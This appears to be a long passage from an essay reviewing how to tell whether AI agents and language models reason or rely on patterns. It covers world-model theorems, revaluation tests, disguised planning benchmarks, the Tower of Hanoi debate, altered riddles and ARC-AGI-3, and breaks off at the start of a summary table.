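An agent rarely has to work everything out in a single pass. The delivery robot can run its network again at every junction. Someone who can see the five cups doesn't need to remember any swaps, because the cups' current order already reflects them all. This is Brooks's idea that the world is its own best model.

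Acting and then looking at the result can do the same job as writing a step and reading it back, because the result becomes input for the next pass. The limits proved by He and colleagues are for a fixed number of passes, so they don't apply to an agent that can take more actions on longer tasks. Blockhead works this way. It needs only a small circuit because the blocks and its markers record how much of the stack it has copied.

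This works only if the agent can see what it needs. If someone covers the cups and only reads out a list of swaps, looking at the table won't help.

The agent also has to make progress. In an example equivalent to one from Jonsson and Backstrom, a robot's goal is to turn on a lamp in a room that also has a fan. When the fan is on, its planner returns a plan to turn the fan off and then the lamp on. When the fan is off, it returns a plan to turn the fan on and then the lamp on. Either plan would work, but if the robot replans after each action, it will switch the fan on and off forever. Always taking the first step of a shortest plan avoids this, because each action then leaves one fewer to go.

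Errors that can't be undone are a more serious problem. If the 100 switches in the earlier puzzle didn't lock, a tiny rule would always succeed eventually: go to the next combination, as if counting in binary, until every door can open. The robot wouldn't need to remember which combinations it had tried, because the switches would show how far it had counted. This would be useless in practice, since it might take 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but the robot could recover from any mistake. If the switches lock, the robot can't use them to try things out and has to choose correctly the first time, which may require working out the consequences somewhere other than in the building.

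Irreversible actions don't always require this, because the danger may be visible in advance, as it often seems to be in chess. But an agent that relies on acting and then observing the result is likely to fail when a fatal action looks as good as the right one until it is too late. If a robot's battery lasts for only one of two detours, for instance, both corridors may look the same when the robot has to choose.

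### Not knowing which rules hold

So far, the machine has known how its world works. In an unseen situation it may not, because its training may fit several sets of rules. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) call this implicit partial observability. Even if the machine can see everything around it, it doesn't know which set of rules applies. It may then do best to gather information first and adapt to what it finds, even though this would have wasted time in training.

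A guessing game illustrates this argument. The agent sees a picture and has to name what it shows. If it is wrong, it loses a point and guesses again about the same picture. The agent can learn the right answers for the training pictures, so a policy that always names the most likely label is perfect on them. On a new picture, the same policy may keep giving the same wrong answer.

Suppose the agent should give a new picture a 70% chance of being a boot, 20% of being a shoe and 10% of being a sandal. Each wrong guess loses a point, and the game stops after 20 of them. If the agent always says "boot", it is right the first time in 70% of cases and loses 20 points in the rest, so it loses 6 points on average. If it rules out each wrong answer and tries the next most likely one, it loses 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 points on average. An agent that can't remember its guesses loses about 1.6 points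 on average if it chooses labels at random with the best fixed odds.

So the best policy in training and the best policy on new pictures can differ even if the agent's estimates are reasonable. This is a strong objection to a policy that responds only to the current picture. But a policy may also take the history as input, and then "name the most likely label you haven't tried" is just another fixed rule. The agent needs memory to follow it, but doesn't obviously need to reason.

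### Adaptation as a learned response

Training can produce rules of this kind without anyone writing them. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a network with a memory to choose between slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. They gave it many such problems, with its earlier choices and rewards as input. After training, they stopped changing its adjustable numbers and gave it new problems. It still tried the machines and then favoured the better one, doing about as well as methods people had designed for the task. It adapted entirely through changes in its internal activity.

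The Adaptive Agent Team (2023) at DeepMind did something similar on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their agent performed tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The tasks could have hidden rules, such as what happens when two objects touch. The agent had several attempts at each task and could use what it learned in one attempt in the next. On tasks it had not trained on, it improved about as quickly as people did.

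These results show that an agent can learn how to adapt, so a machine can cope with some new rules without a separately designed reasoning program. But they don't show that the agent adapts without reasoning. The team described their agent's exploration as driven by hypotheses. If it represented possible rules and their consequences, and used these to choose its tests, it was reasoning. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained by a model-free method behaved as if it were using a model of the task, but behaviour alone can't establish whether it was.

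The new problems also came from the same general source as the training problems. An agent that has practised on thousands of slot machines has learned that trying one risks little and that a machine's past payouts help predict its future ones. The delivery robot could learn to try each door handle and take another route if the door is locked, and this would work for new combinations of locked doors. But if the next building has a door that locks the whole floor when anyone touches the handle, the robot would cause the lockdown by trying it.

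## The proof that capable goal pursuers carry a model of their world

A machine that handles many different tasks presumably has some information about what its actions do, even if nobody knows how it chooses them. Richens and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about world models. The theorem assumes only that the machine reaches enough goals reliably enough, regardless of how it was designed or trained.

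### The world, the goals and the agent

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*. For the delivery robot, a state might be its location and the position of every door, and *P* might be the 70% chance that a push opens a stiff door. The agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

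This last condition excludes environments where mistakes are permanent, so the theorem doesn't apply to switches that lock once set, or to chess, where captured pieces never return. Those are the tasks for which Kirsh expected present cues to be insufficient.

The simplest goal is to reach a particular state, or to take a particular action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be joined in sequence or as alternatives. The sequence "kitchen, then mail room, then charger" has depth *n* = 3. As an example of alternatives, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

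The proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and that its failure rate relative to the best possible policy is at most δ for every goal up to depth *n*.

### The bound

Theorem 1 states that anyone who can ask such an agent to pursue different goals can work out an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with error

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* = 0.5, δ = 0 and *n* = 51, the error is at most 0.1, so the estimate lies between 40% and 60%. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best policy (δ = 0.5), the maximum error rises to about 0.14. An agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best policy would still give an estimate within 0.1 if it maintained that relative success rate on goals of depth 5,001. So an unreliable agent can contain an accurate model, provided that it maintains its relative success rate on very deep goals.

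For a rare event with *P* = 0.01, the limit on the error for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. So the robot could meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that a door jams one time in a hundred.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose the robot can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can beep first and then push the stiff door 25 times, with at most *k* pushes opening it, or it can flash its light first and then push the door 25 times, with more than *k* pushes opening it. It can take as long as it likes to return to the door between pushes. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so the best it can do is pick the likelier alternative, and its first action reveals which one it picked.

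The researcher repeats the question with larger values of *k*. If each of the 25 pushes has a 70% chance of opening the door, the chance of at most 17 openings is 48.8%, and the chance of at most 18 is 65.9%. A perfect robot therefore switches from flashing to beeping at *k* = 18. The researcher subtracts a half from 18 and divides by the number of pushes, which gives 17.5/25 = 0.70.

A robot with δ = 0.5 can pick the less likely alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. The robot might therefore switch at 17, 18 or 19, so the estimate would be between 0.66 and 0.74. Each question has depth 51, because it has one sub-goal for the first action and two for each push. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole model.

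### Immediate goals and single goals

Theorem 2 concerns agents that pursue only immediate goals, which must come true right after the first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is perfect at all such goals, its policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability. The agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. If two doors are equally likely to open, the robot is right to push either one, whether they open 1% or 99% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with something like Brooks's robots, which respond to whatever is in front of them.

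Theorem 1 also does not cover an agent with one distant goal. In a world with 20 states and five actions, a policy that depends only on the current state is a list of 20 choices. There are 5²⁰ such lists, so knowing the agent's policy gives about 46 bits of information, far too little to determine the world's 2,000 transition probabilities with any precision. A network trained only to win at chess is closer to this case than to the agent in Theorem 1.

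The idea behind the theorem goes back at least to Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem", which is famous for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that the 1970 theorem proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a controller which keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby treated this fixed response as a model. But the response could be the same in every state, so a heater that is always on could count as a model of a room that always needs heating.

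Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem shows that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves as if it were acting on beliefs about the world, but these beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem recovers the world's actual probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds at its goals.

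### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each amount of random experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simpler procedure than the one in the proof.

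All of the agents broke the theorem's assumptions. At every depth tested, they failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked, and for goals of depth 50 its average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. Agents that could handle goals four times as deep therefore had about half the error.

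Querying the same agent with deeper goals soon stopped reducing the error. For the agents with the most experience, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and was still 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience, which no extraction method could make up for. They had tried each action in each state only about 100 times on average.

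But these agents were model-based, meaning that each had built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The extraction method had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

### How demanding the assumptions are

As stated, Theorem 1 assumes that the agent succeeds on an enormous number of goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that this number grows doubly exponentially with depth. But the proof uses only a small fraction of these goals. The 20-state world has 2,000 transitions, and with 25 questions about each, the agent has to do well on about 50,000 goals.

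Cifuentes also proved that simpler goals are enough. The researcher can ask the robot to choose between five openings in a row and two failures in a row, with no need to count successes. If *P* = 0.7, the five openings have a probability of about 17% and the two failures 9%, so a perfect robot picks the openings. If the choice is between five openings in a row and a single failure, which has a probability of 30%, it picks the failure. From these two choices alone, the researcher can tell that *P* is between about 0.65 and 0.76.

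The assumption therefore involves fewer goals than it seems to, but those goals are very unusual. A robot might deliver mail perfectly to any room in the building and still be very bad at betting on how many of its next 25 pushes will open a door. The theorem doesn't imply that such a robot has an accurate model. Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would probably work too, but they leave identifying them to future work. Until someone does, the theorem is hard to apply to a machine that people have tested only on ordinary tasks.

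The theorem also assumes that the agent never fails completely on any goal in the set. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead assumes that the agent does well on average. Its proof uses the fact that choosing the wrong side of a bet hurts performance only slightly when the two sides are almost equally likely, but a lot when they aren't. An agent that does well on average must therefore usually be right about the lopsided bets, and these are enough to estimate the probabilities.

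This makes the result apply to more realistic agents but weakens the guarantee. Only part of Nayebi's bound shrinks as the number of attempts grows; the rest depends on the average failure rate. For an agent with an average failure rate of 4%, the bound on the average error never falls below 0.04, however deep the goals are. Under Theorem 1, by contrast, deep enough goals can make the error arbitrarily small.

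Another difficulty is that an agent may choose at random. If the robot tossed a coin to decide whether to beep or flash, it would pick the likelier alternative half the time. Its failure rate on these goals would never exceed 0.5, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, but the extension requires δ to be below 0.5 and gives a looser bound.

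### When the agent can't see everything

The delivery robot can't see a locked door round the corner, so a theorem that assumes it always knows the full state has limited relevance. Cifuentes proved that the result still holds when the agent receives only partial observations, even if every state looks the same to it.

There are two explanations. The first is that the goals still refer to the actual states of the world, so a blindfolded robot can achieve a goal without realising it. The second is that the goals in the proof require almost no skill after the first action. Once the robot has beeped or flashed, it can move at random, because it will eventually push the door 25 times and there is no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes observes that moving at random is optimal here, so the only "reasoning" is in the first choice. A penalty for slowness might make the result false.

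The conclusion could change if goals referred only to what the agent observes. In a world where every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so an optimal agent wouldn't need to know them. Cifuentes left open which probabilities an agent would have to know in less extreme cases.

Nayebi's tests concern what the agent will observe. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so success on these tests doesn't determine the transition probabilities without further assumptions. Nayebi proved that the agent's memory must still distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions. Suppose two corridors look identical, but one ends at a locked door. A robot that can reliably bet on what it will find has to remember which corridor it took, though it doesn't need to know why the door is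 locked.

These results are compatible because the two authors tested different things. Nayebi's version seems more relevant to a machine in a real building, since people can usually train and test a machine only on outcomes they can observe. It also requires less of the machine, which must be able to predict what it will observe but doesn't need to know the hidden workings that produce those observations.

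### When the rules change

Theorem 1 assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed, so it covers new goals but not changes to the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) had already studied such changes in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of them must have learned a causal model, which represents what affects what.

Suppose a corridor light is on exactly when the door beneath it is unlocked. An electrician then fixes the light permanently on, and a robot has to guess whether the door is unlocked. If the light controls the lock, the robot should guess "unlocked". If the lock used to control the light, the light is no longer informative, and the robot should go by how often the door is unlocked. If the door is usually locked, a good robot's guess therefore reveals which way the causation runs. The proof also recovers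 the probabilities, using changes that happen only some of the time and how often they must happen before the agent's best guess switches.

Richens and Everitt defined an agent's regret as the gap between its expected score and the best possible one. They proved that for almost all tasks of this kind, if an agent has zero regret after every such change, its behavior is enough to work out the full causal model of everything that affects its score. If its regret is small, its behavior gives an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy after any of these changes. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the score varies but not its average.

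This result comes closer than Theorem 1 to a claim about unseen situations, but it has two important limits. First, it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is reasonable for guessing whether a door is unlocked but not for walking through the building. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

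The second limit is that the agent is told what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* notes that all of these proofs treat the agent as a function from a known task or environment to a policy, and recover the model by varying that input. But the electrician may not leave a note, and the robot would then have to discover the change from its own experience and remember it. Richens and Everitt's theorem describes what an agent must know to respond well to a change it has been told about, but does not cover how the agent detects one.

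### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free shortcut, which is reasonable if it means that an agent can't achieve a wide range of deep goals without information about how its world works. They say they proved the existence of a model in the policy, "not its specific use", so the proof doesn't show that such an agent must plan. It is easy to read the conclusion that way, especially since the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), includes the word "need". They also accept that slow, deliberate planning isn't necessary in every situation, since people often deal with new tasks through quick heuristics or by comparing them to familiar ones.

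An agent's policy can contain a world model even if the agent doesn't reason under the working definition. Suppose the 20 states are rooms, and an agent has a table with the right first action for each of the 50,000 betting goals. After that first action, it moves at random. By Cifuentes's argument, it does as well as any agent could on all of these goals, so its policy contains a world model. If a move has a 70% chance of succeeding, the relevant part of the table lists "flash" up to *k* = 17 and "beep" from 18 onwards. An observer can work out the probability from where the entries change, although no entry contains it and the agent never predicts what the move will do.

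Now someone asks the agent to reach the kitchen before its battery runs out. The world model in its table contains enough information for a planner to find the best route. But the agent has no planner and no entry for this goal, so it can't use the model and wanders at random until the battery dies.

A defender of reasoning could reply that this agent succeeds only on the goals in the proof, whereas Theorem 1 assumes success on every goal up to depth *n*. No table could hold that many entries, so a real agent would have to compute its actions from something more compact, such as a set of transition probabilities and a planner. This is the earlier argument from size. It is a good argument, but a compact learned pattern might also be right often enough, and Theorem 1 doesn't exclude such a pattern because it allows any failure rate below 1.

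The theorem also doesn't require any of the goals to be new. Richens and colleagues describe their agents as generalising, but their definition requires only success, so an agent that had practised every goal during training would satisfy it. So would an agent that succeeded at the goals when it first encountered them. The theorem implies that both agents have a world model, but it doesn't explain how either finds the right action.

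Some of the confusion comes from the term "world model", which people use for anything from a simulator that generates video to the knowledge implicit in a policy, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. A simulator is built to predict what happens next, so a planner can use it directly. The knowledge in a policy may be so tied to particular responses that the agent can't apply it to anything else. An agent's choices on the betting goals don't show which kind of model it has, because an agent with a simulator and a planner would make the same choices as the one with the table. To tell them apart, researchers have to give the agent goals whose answers it couldn't have stored, or examine its mechanism, as they have done for one network's map and navigation.

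## Tests that change the task

An observer who can't see how a machine picks its actions can still distinguish between two possible methods by changing the task in a way that would defeat only one of them. Locking a door can show whether the delivery robot uses a table of turns or a map, but moving its starting point can't. The change mustn't make the task harder in some unrelated way, or the machine may fail whether or not it reasons.

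A detour test can mislead when the barrier is transparent. Many animals will go round an opaque barrier to get food, but if the barrier is transparent, many of them, and human infants too, keep reaching straight for the food and bumping into it. Kralik, Shi and colleagues (2016) point out in *From low to high cognition* that monkeys tend to solve the problem if they have already dealt with an opaque barrier. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that an animal can't plan a detour or hold itself back. They suggest that the monkeys do plan, using a model of the scene that leaves out the barrier.

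Kralik and colleagues also simulated a detour task. One planner could represent only the obstacles it could see, so it kept choosing the direct route. Another inferred an obstacle wherever something stopped it, added the obstacle to its map and found a way round. So a machine that fails to take a detour may be reasoning from a wrong map.

### Swapping rewards or connections

Psychologists who study learning use "revaluation" tests, in which they change the end of a familiar route and then check whether the learner chooses differently at the start.

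Suppose the robot can start in room 1 or room 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where the robot earns 10 points. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where it earns 1 point. Once the robot has learned to prefer room 1, the researcher changes something near the end and lets the robot experience the change by starting only in rooms 3 and 4. Then the researcher lets it choose between rooms 1 and 2 again. The robot hasn't travelled from either room since the change, so it can choose correctly only if it connects what it has just learned to rooms 1 and 2.

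In one version of the test, the researcher swaps the rewards, so that room 5 gives 1 point and room 6 gives 10. In another, the researcher keeps the rewards in place but changes the connections, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. Room 2 becomes the better starting room in both versions.

A learner that stores only values has a value of 10 for room 1 and 1 for room 2. It has had no new experience in those rooms that would change these values, so it picks room 1 and is wrong both times. The simulated ravens in Lind's study learned values of this kind.

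A planner stores which room follows which and how many points each room gives. When the rewards change, it traces 1 → 3 → 5 for 1 point and 2 → 4 → 6 for 10. When the connections change instead, it traces 1 → 3 → 6 for 1 point and 2 → 4 → 5 for 10, so it picks room 2 both times.

There is also a learner in between, which uses the "successor representation". For each room, it stores how often the robot will, on average, visit every other room afterwards. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains, these numbers can be combined with the rewards to give the value of a starting point *s*:

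*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s′*) *R*(*s′*),

where *R*(*s′*) is the reward in room *s′* and *M*(*s*, *s′*) is the expected number of visits to it, with later visits usually counting for less. If all visits count equally, *M*(1, 5) = 1 and *M*(1, 6) = 0. After the rewards change, the learner calculates that room 1 is worth 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1 and room 2 is worth 10, so it picks room 2. After the connections change, its record still has room 1 leading to room 5. It values room 1 at 10 and picks it, and it will go on doing so until it has travelled from room 1 again.

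Researchers have often treated adapting to a changed reward as evidence of planning. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, call it the litmus test that separates goal-directed choice from habit. The lever-pressing rats passed it. The same review cites a 1929 experiment in which rats explored a maze with no food in it, later found food there, and went straight to it the next time. But a learner with stored expectations could produce both results without tracing any paths. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers traditionally took success on either version of the test as a sign of model-based learning. Only success on the version that changes the connections seems to justify that conclusion.

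The learner with stored expectations doesn't fit neatly into either side of the dispute. It represents what will follow from a choice, so its choice isn't a pattern-based response. But it only multiplies and adds numbers it already has, without imagining moving from one room to the next, so it isn't reasoning under the working definition either. It copes with a new goal but fails when the rules change, which matches the ladder of novelty, where changed rules rank above a new goal.

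People seem to combine planning with stored expectations. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, 58 participants watched sequences of images that stood for rooms, then said which starting image they preferred. They changed their preferences when either the rewards or the connections between rooms changed, but more so when the rewards changed. They also took longer to answer when the connections had changed. A pure planner should have adapted equally well to both changes, and a learner with only stored expectations shouldn't have adapted to new connections at all.

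A planner that learns new rewards faster than new connections could show a similar difference, and *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner as a rival explanation. Another version of the test can help separate the two explanations. Suppose room 4 also has a door to room 8, which the robot has learned to ignore because room 8 had no points. The researcher then puts 20 points in room 8. Only a reward has changed, so a planner that learns rewards quickly should now pick room 2. A learner that relies on stored expectations picks room 1, because it still expects room 2 to lead to room 6, where the robot used to go.

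### Planning problems in disguise

A revaluation test works because the researcher controls everything the learner has experienced. Nobody has that control over a large language model. Its training text may contain a planning puzzle and its solution many times, so researchers have tried disguising the puzzles.

The usual starting point is Blocksworld, in which a program has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. PlanBench, a test set from 2023, used Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. A version called Mystery Blocksworld kept the same rules but replaced the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words. Early language models were unreliable on the ordinary problems, and some solved none of the renamed ones. Critics took this as strong evidence that the models matched patterns and couldn't plan.

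That evidence is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and updated their results with newer models in 2026. They wrote 45 new problems for each of eight planning-competition domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and truck deliveries. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. Each model received a formal description of the actions, starting state and goal, and had to write a complete plan without using other software. A separate program checked every plan.

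The researchers then replaced the name of every action, condition and object with a random string. A model that works from the stated rules could still solve the scrambled problems, but one that relies on what it knows about trucks and parcels should fail. The change doesn't affect classical planners, the modern relatives of STRIPS, because they don't use the meanings of names.

| System | Ordinary names (of 360) | Scrambled names (of 360) |
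|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 apparently depended on the names for the few problems it could solve. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of 245, so familiar words can't explain most of its successes. The losses may overstate how much the models rely on meaning, because scrambling probably makes the problems harder in other ways. For example, random strings are hard to keep apart over a long plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more before answering the scrambled problems, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (short pieces of text).

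Gemini 3.1 Pro's written working shows that it often identified the puzzle despite the disguise. It identified Sokoban, for instance, from rules that described pushing things around a grid. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Some of its success on the first four could therefore come from training on similar problems.

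The number of problems the model solved fell from 104 to 97 on the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the other four, a loss of seven in each case. If recognition explained the good results, the loss should have been smaller on the recognised domains, so this is fairly good evidence that the model wasn't just recalling familiar puzzles. But it may have recognised some puzzles without writing that down, and the results varied between individual domains, with seven fewer problems solved in Floortile and four more in Transport.

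Scrambling the names still can't show whether a model is applying a learned method or searching. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This works for any arrangement without comparing alternatives, much like the procedure in Chapman's Blockhead. The leading models did best in domains with repetitive solutions. In Sokoban, where a careless push can trap a box permanently, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 ordinary problems, while the best classical planner solved 22.

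A model that follows a learned method may still be reasoning if it works out each new state from the last. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro's thinking on Blocksworld problems grew longer in proportion to the plan's complexity. Summaries of that thinking listed which blocks had to be removed before others could move. This looks like step-by-step work, but it doesn't prove that the plan depended on the written thinking.

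Success at planning may also require more than one ability. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. Some asked which actions the rules allow at a given moment, or what an action would change. Others asked what could never be reached, or what every successful plan must bring about along the way. The researchers then compared statistical models of the results. The one they preferred gives each language model two abilities, *θ₁* and *θ₂*, and each question two difficulties, *b₁* and *b₂*. The probability of a correct answer is

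*σ*(*θ₁* − *b₁*) × *σ*(*θ₂* − *b₂*),

where *σ* converts any number into a probability. Because the two parts are multiplied, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If a language model has a 90% chance on one part of a question and a 20% chance on the other, it has only an 18% chance of answering correctly.

Larger size and written reasoning improved models' ability to judge single actions and their immediate effects, but did little for their ability to judge what is reachable at all. If this is right, a model could become much better at following the steps of a plan while remaining poor at surveying where different plans might lead, which is closer to search. But the evidence for two separate abilities is modest. Adding the second raised the accuracy of predictions about held-out answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%. Huang and colleagues also tested only fairly small models,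 with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the larger models that rival classical planners.

### Making the puzzle longer

Another approach keeps the rules and the names but makes the puzzle bigger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple paper that reported the collapse, did this with four puzzles, of which the Tower of Hanoi is the best known. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopping place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

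Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write out long reasoning with versions of the same models that don't. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium ones, but on large ones the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely changed the size at which the collapse happened. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities.

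Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, correctly pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles Apple's researchers set can't be solved. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, but the researchers counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi task tested whether models would write out very long lists of moves. When he asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models did very well, though he ran only a few trials.

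A sudden collapse can also result from small errors that accumulate. If a machine gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *T* moves without a mistake is *pᵀ*. At 99% per move, it solves five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. On a graph, the machine would appear to lose the ability suddenly, even though its accuracy per move stays the same.

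In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but defended their main conclusion. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens the models could write. The models also tended to make their first mistake at around move 40 of 255, which is hard to explain as a decision to save space. Standard programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, so a model could pass the program test by writing one from memory.

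Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found support for both sides. The model began to struggle at about eight Hanoi disks even when they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer wasn't the whole problem. But when they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. With the larger boat, the model can presumably repeat a short routine until everyone is across, as on the delivery robot's twelve-stop trip.

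Later results don't support a fixed limit on the number of steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of rearrangement puzzles at a depth of 10 and 34% at a depth of 30. With a constant error rate per step, it would have solved about 47% at a depth of 30, so it seems to have made mistakes more often per step in longer problems. The paper attributes this to the extended reasoning itself, though these figures alone can't show that. By contrast, newer models in the study by Corrêa and colleagues produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729.

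The larger problem with this kind of test is that both sides of the dispute can explain a collapse in performance. A machine that matches patterns might run out of familiar ones, and a machine that reasons might lose track of its steps. Checking where the mistakes occur can help distinguish the two. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for a puzzle and has it write both its next move and the resulting state. Researchers can then see whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but wrote down the wrong result. The second kind of error would suggest that the model was working through connected steps, but unreliably.

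### Questions that look familiar

A test can also make the familiar answer wrong while keeping the question easy. One riddle describes a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The familiar answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the trick, since three days after Friday is Monday. They made 30 such pairs of original and changed riddles and gave them to nine language models and 100 people.

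The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones, so the altered questions were not harder in themselves. This makes the test better controlled than scrambling names or adding disks. About nine in ten of the models' mistakes on the altered questions came from answering as if they contained a trick.

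The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue. The models reproduced some riddles almost word for word. The better they had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved the original and the less often they solved the altered version. Recalling a stored answer would produce this pattern, but a general weakness with odd questions wouldn't.

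People mostly gave the literal answer to the same wording, although a question ending in "How is this possible?" suggests a trick and may make it reasonable to look for one. A more serious limitation is that none of the nine models used its extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore show what these models tend to do when they answer straight away. Even then, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually gave the literal answer once the trick had been removed.

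The developers of Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, presented it as a general model of human cognition because it predicted new participants' choices so well. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) removed the information needed to do the task by replacing the experiments' instructions with an order to always give the same answer. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions, so it must have been using other clues, perhaps regularities in the participants' earlier choices. This is a good reason to doubt that accurate predictions show an understanding of the task. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, not to obey instructions.

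### Games without instructions

In all of these tests except the last, the machine had the rules and the goal. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to discover from its own moves how each game works and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games.

Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it was released in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test. That result applies only to the models of the time and doesn't show why they failed. To discover the test's rules, an agent has to remember what it has already tried, so an agent with a poor memory could fail even if it could reason about the rules.

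A high score rules out stored responses to particular games as the explanation, provided the games really are new to the model. It doesn't show how the model adapts. Wang and colleagues' network learned how to approach a new slot machine by practising on many others, and a language model could similarly have learned useful habits for exploring games, such as trying each control once and watching what moves. Or it could get the same score by forming ideas about the rules and choosing moves to test them, which would be reasoning.

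### What each test can separate

| Test | What it can separate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
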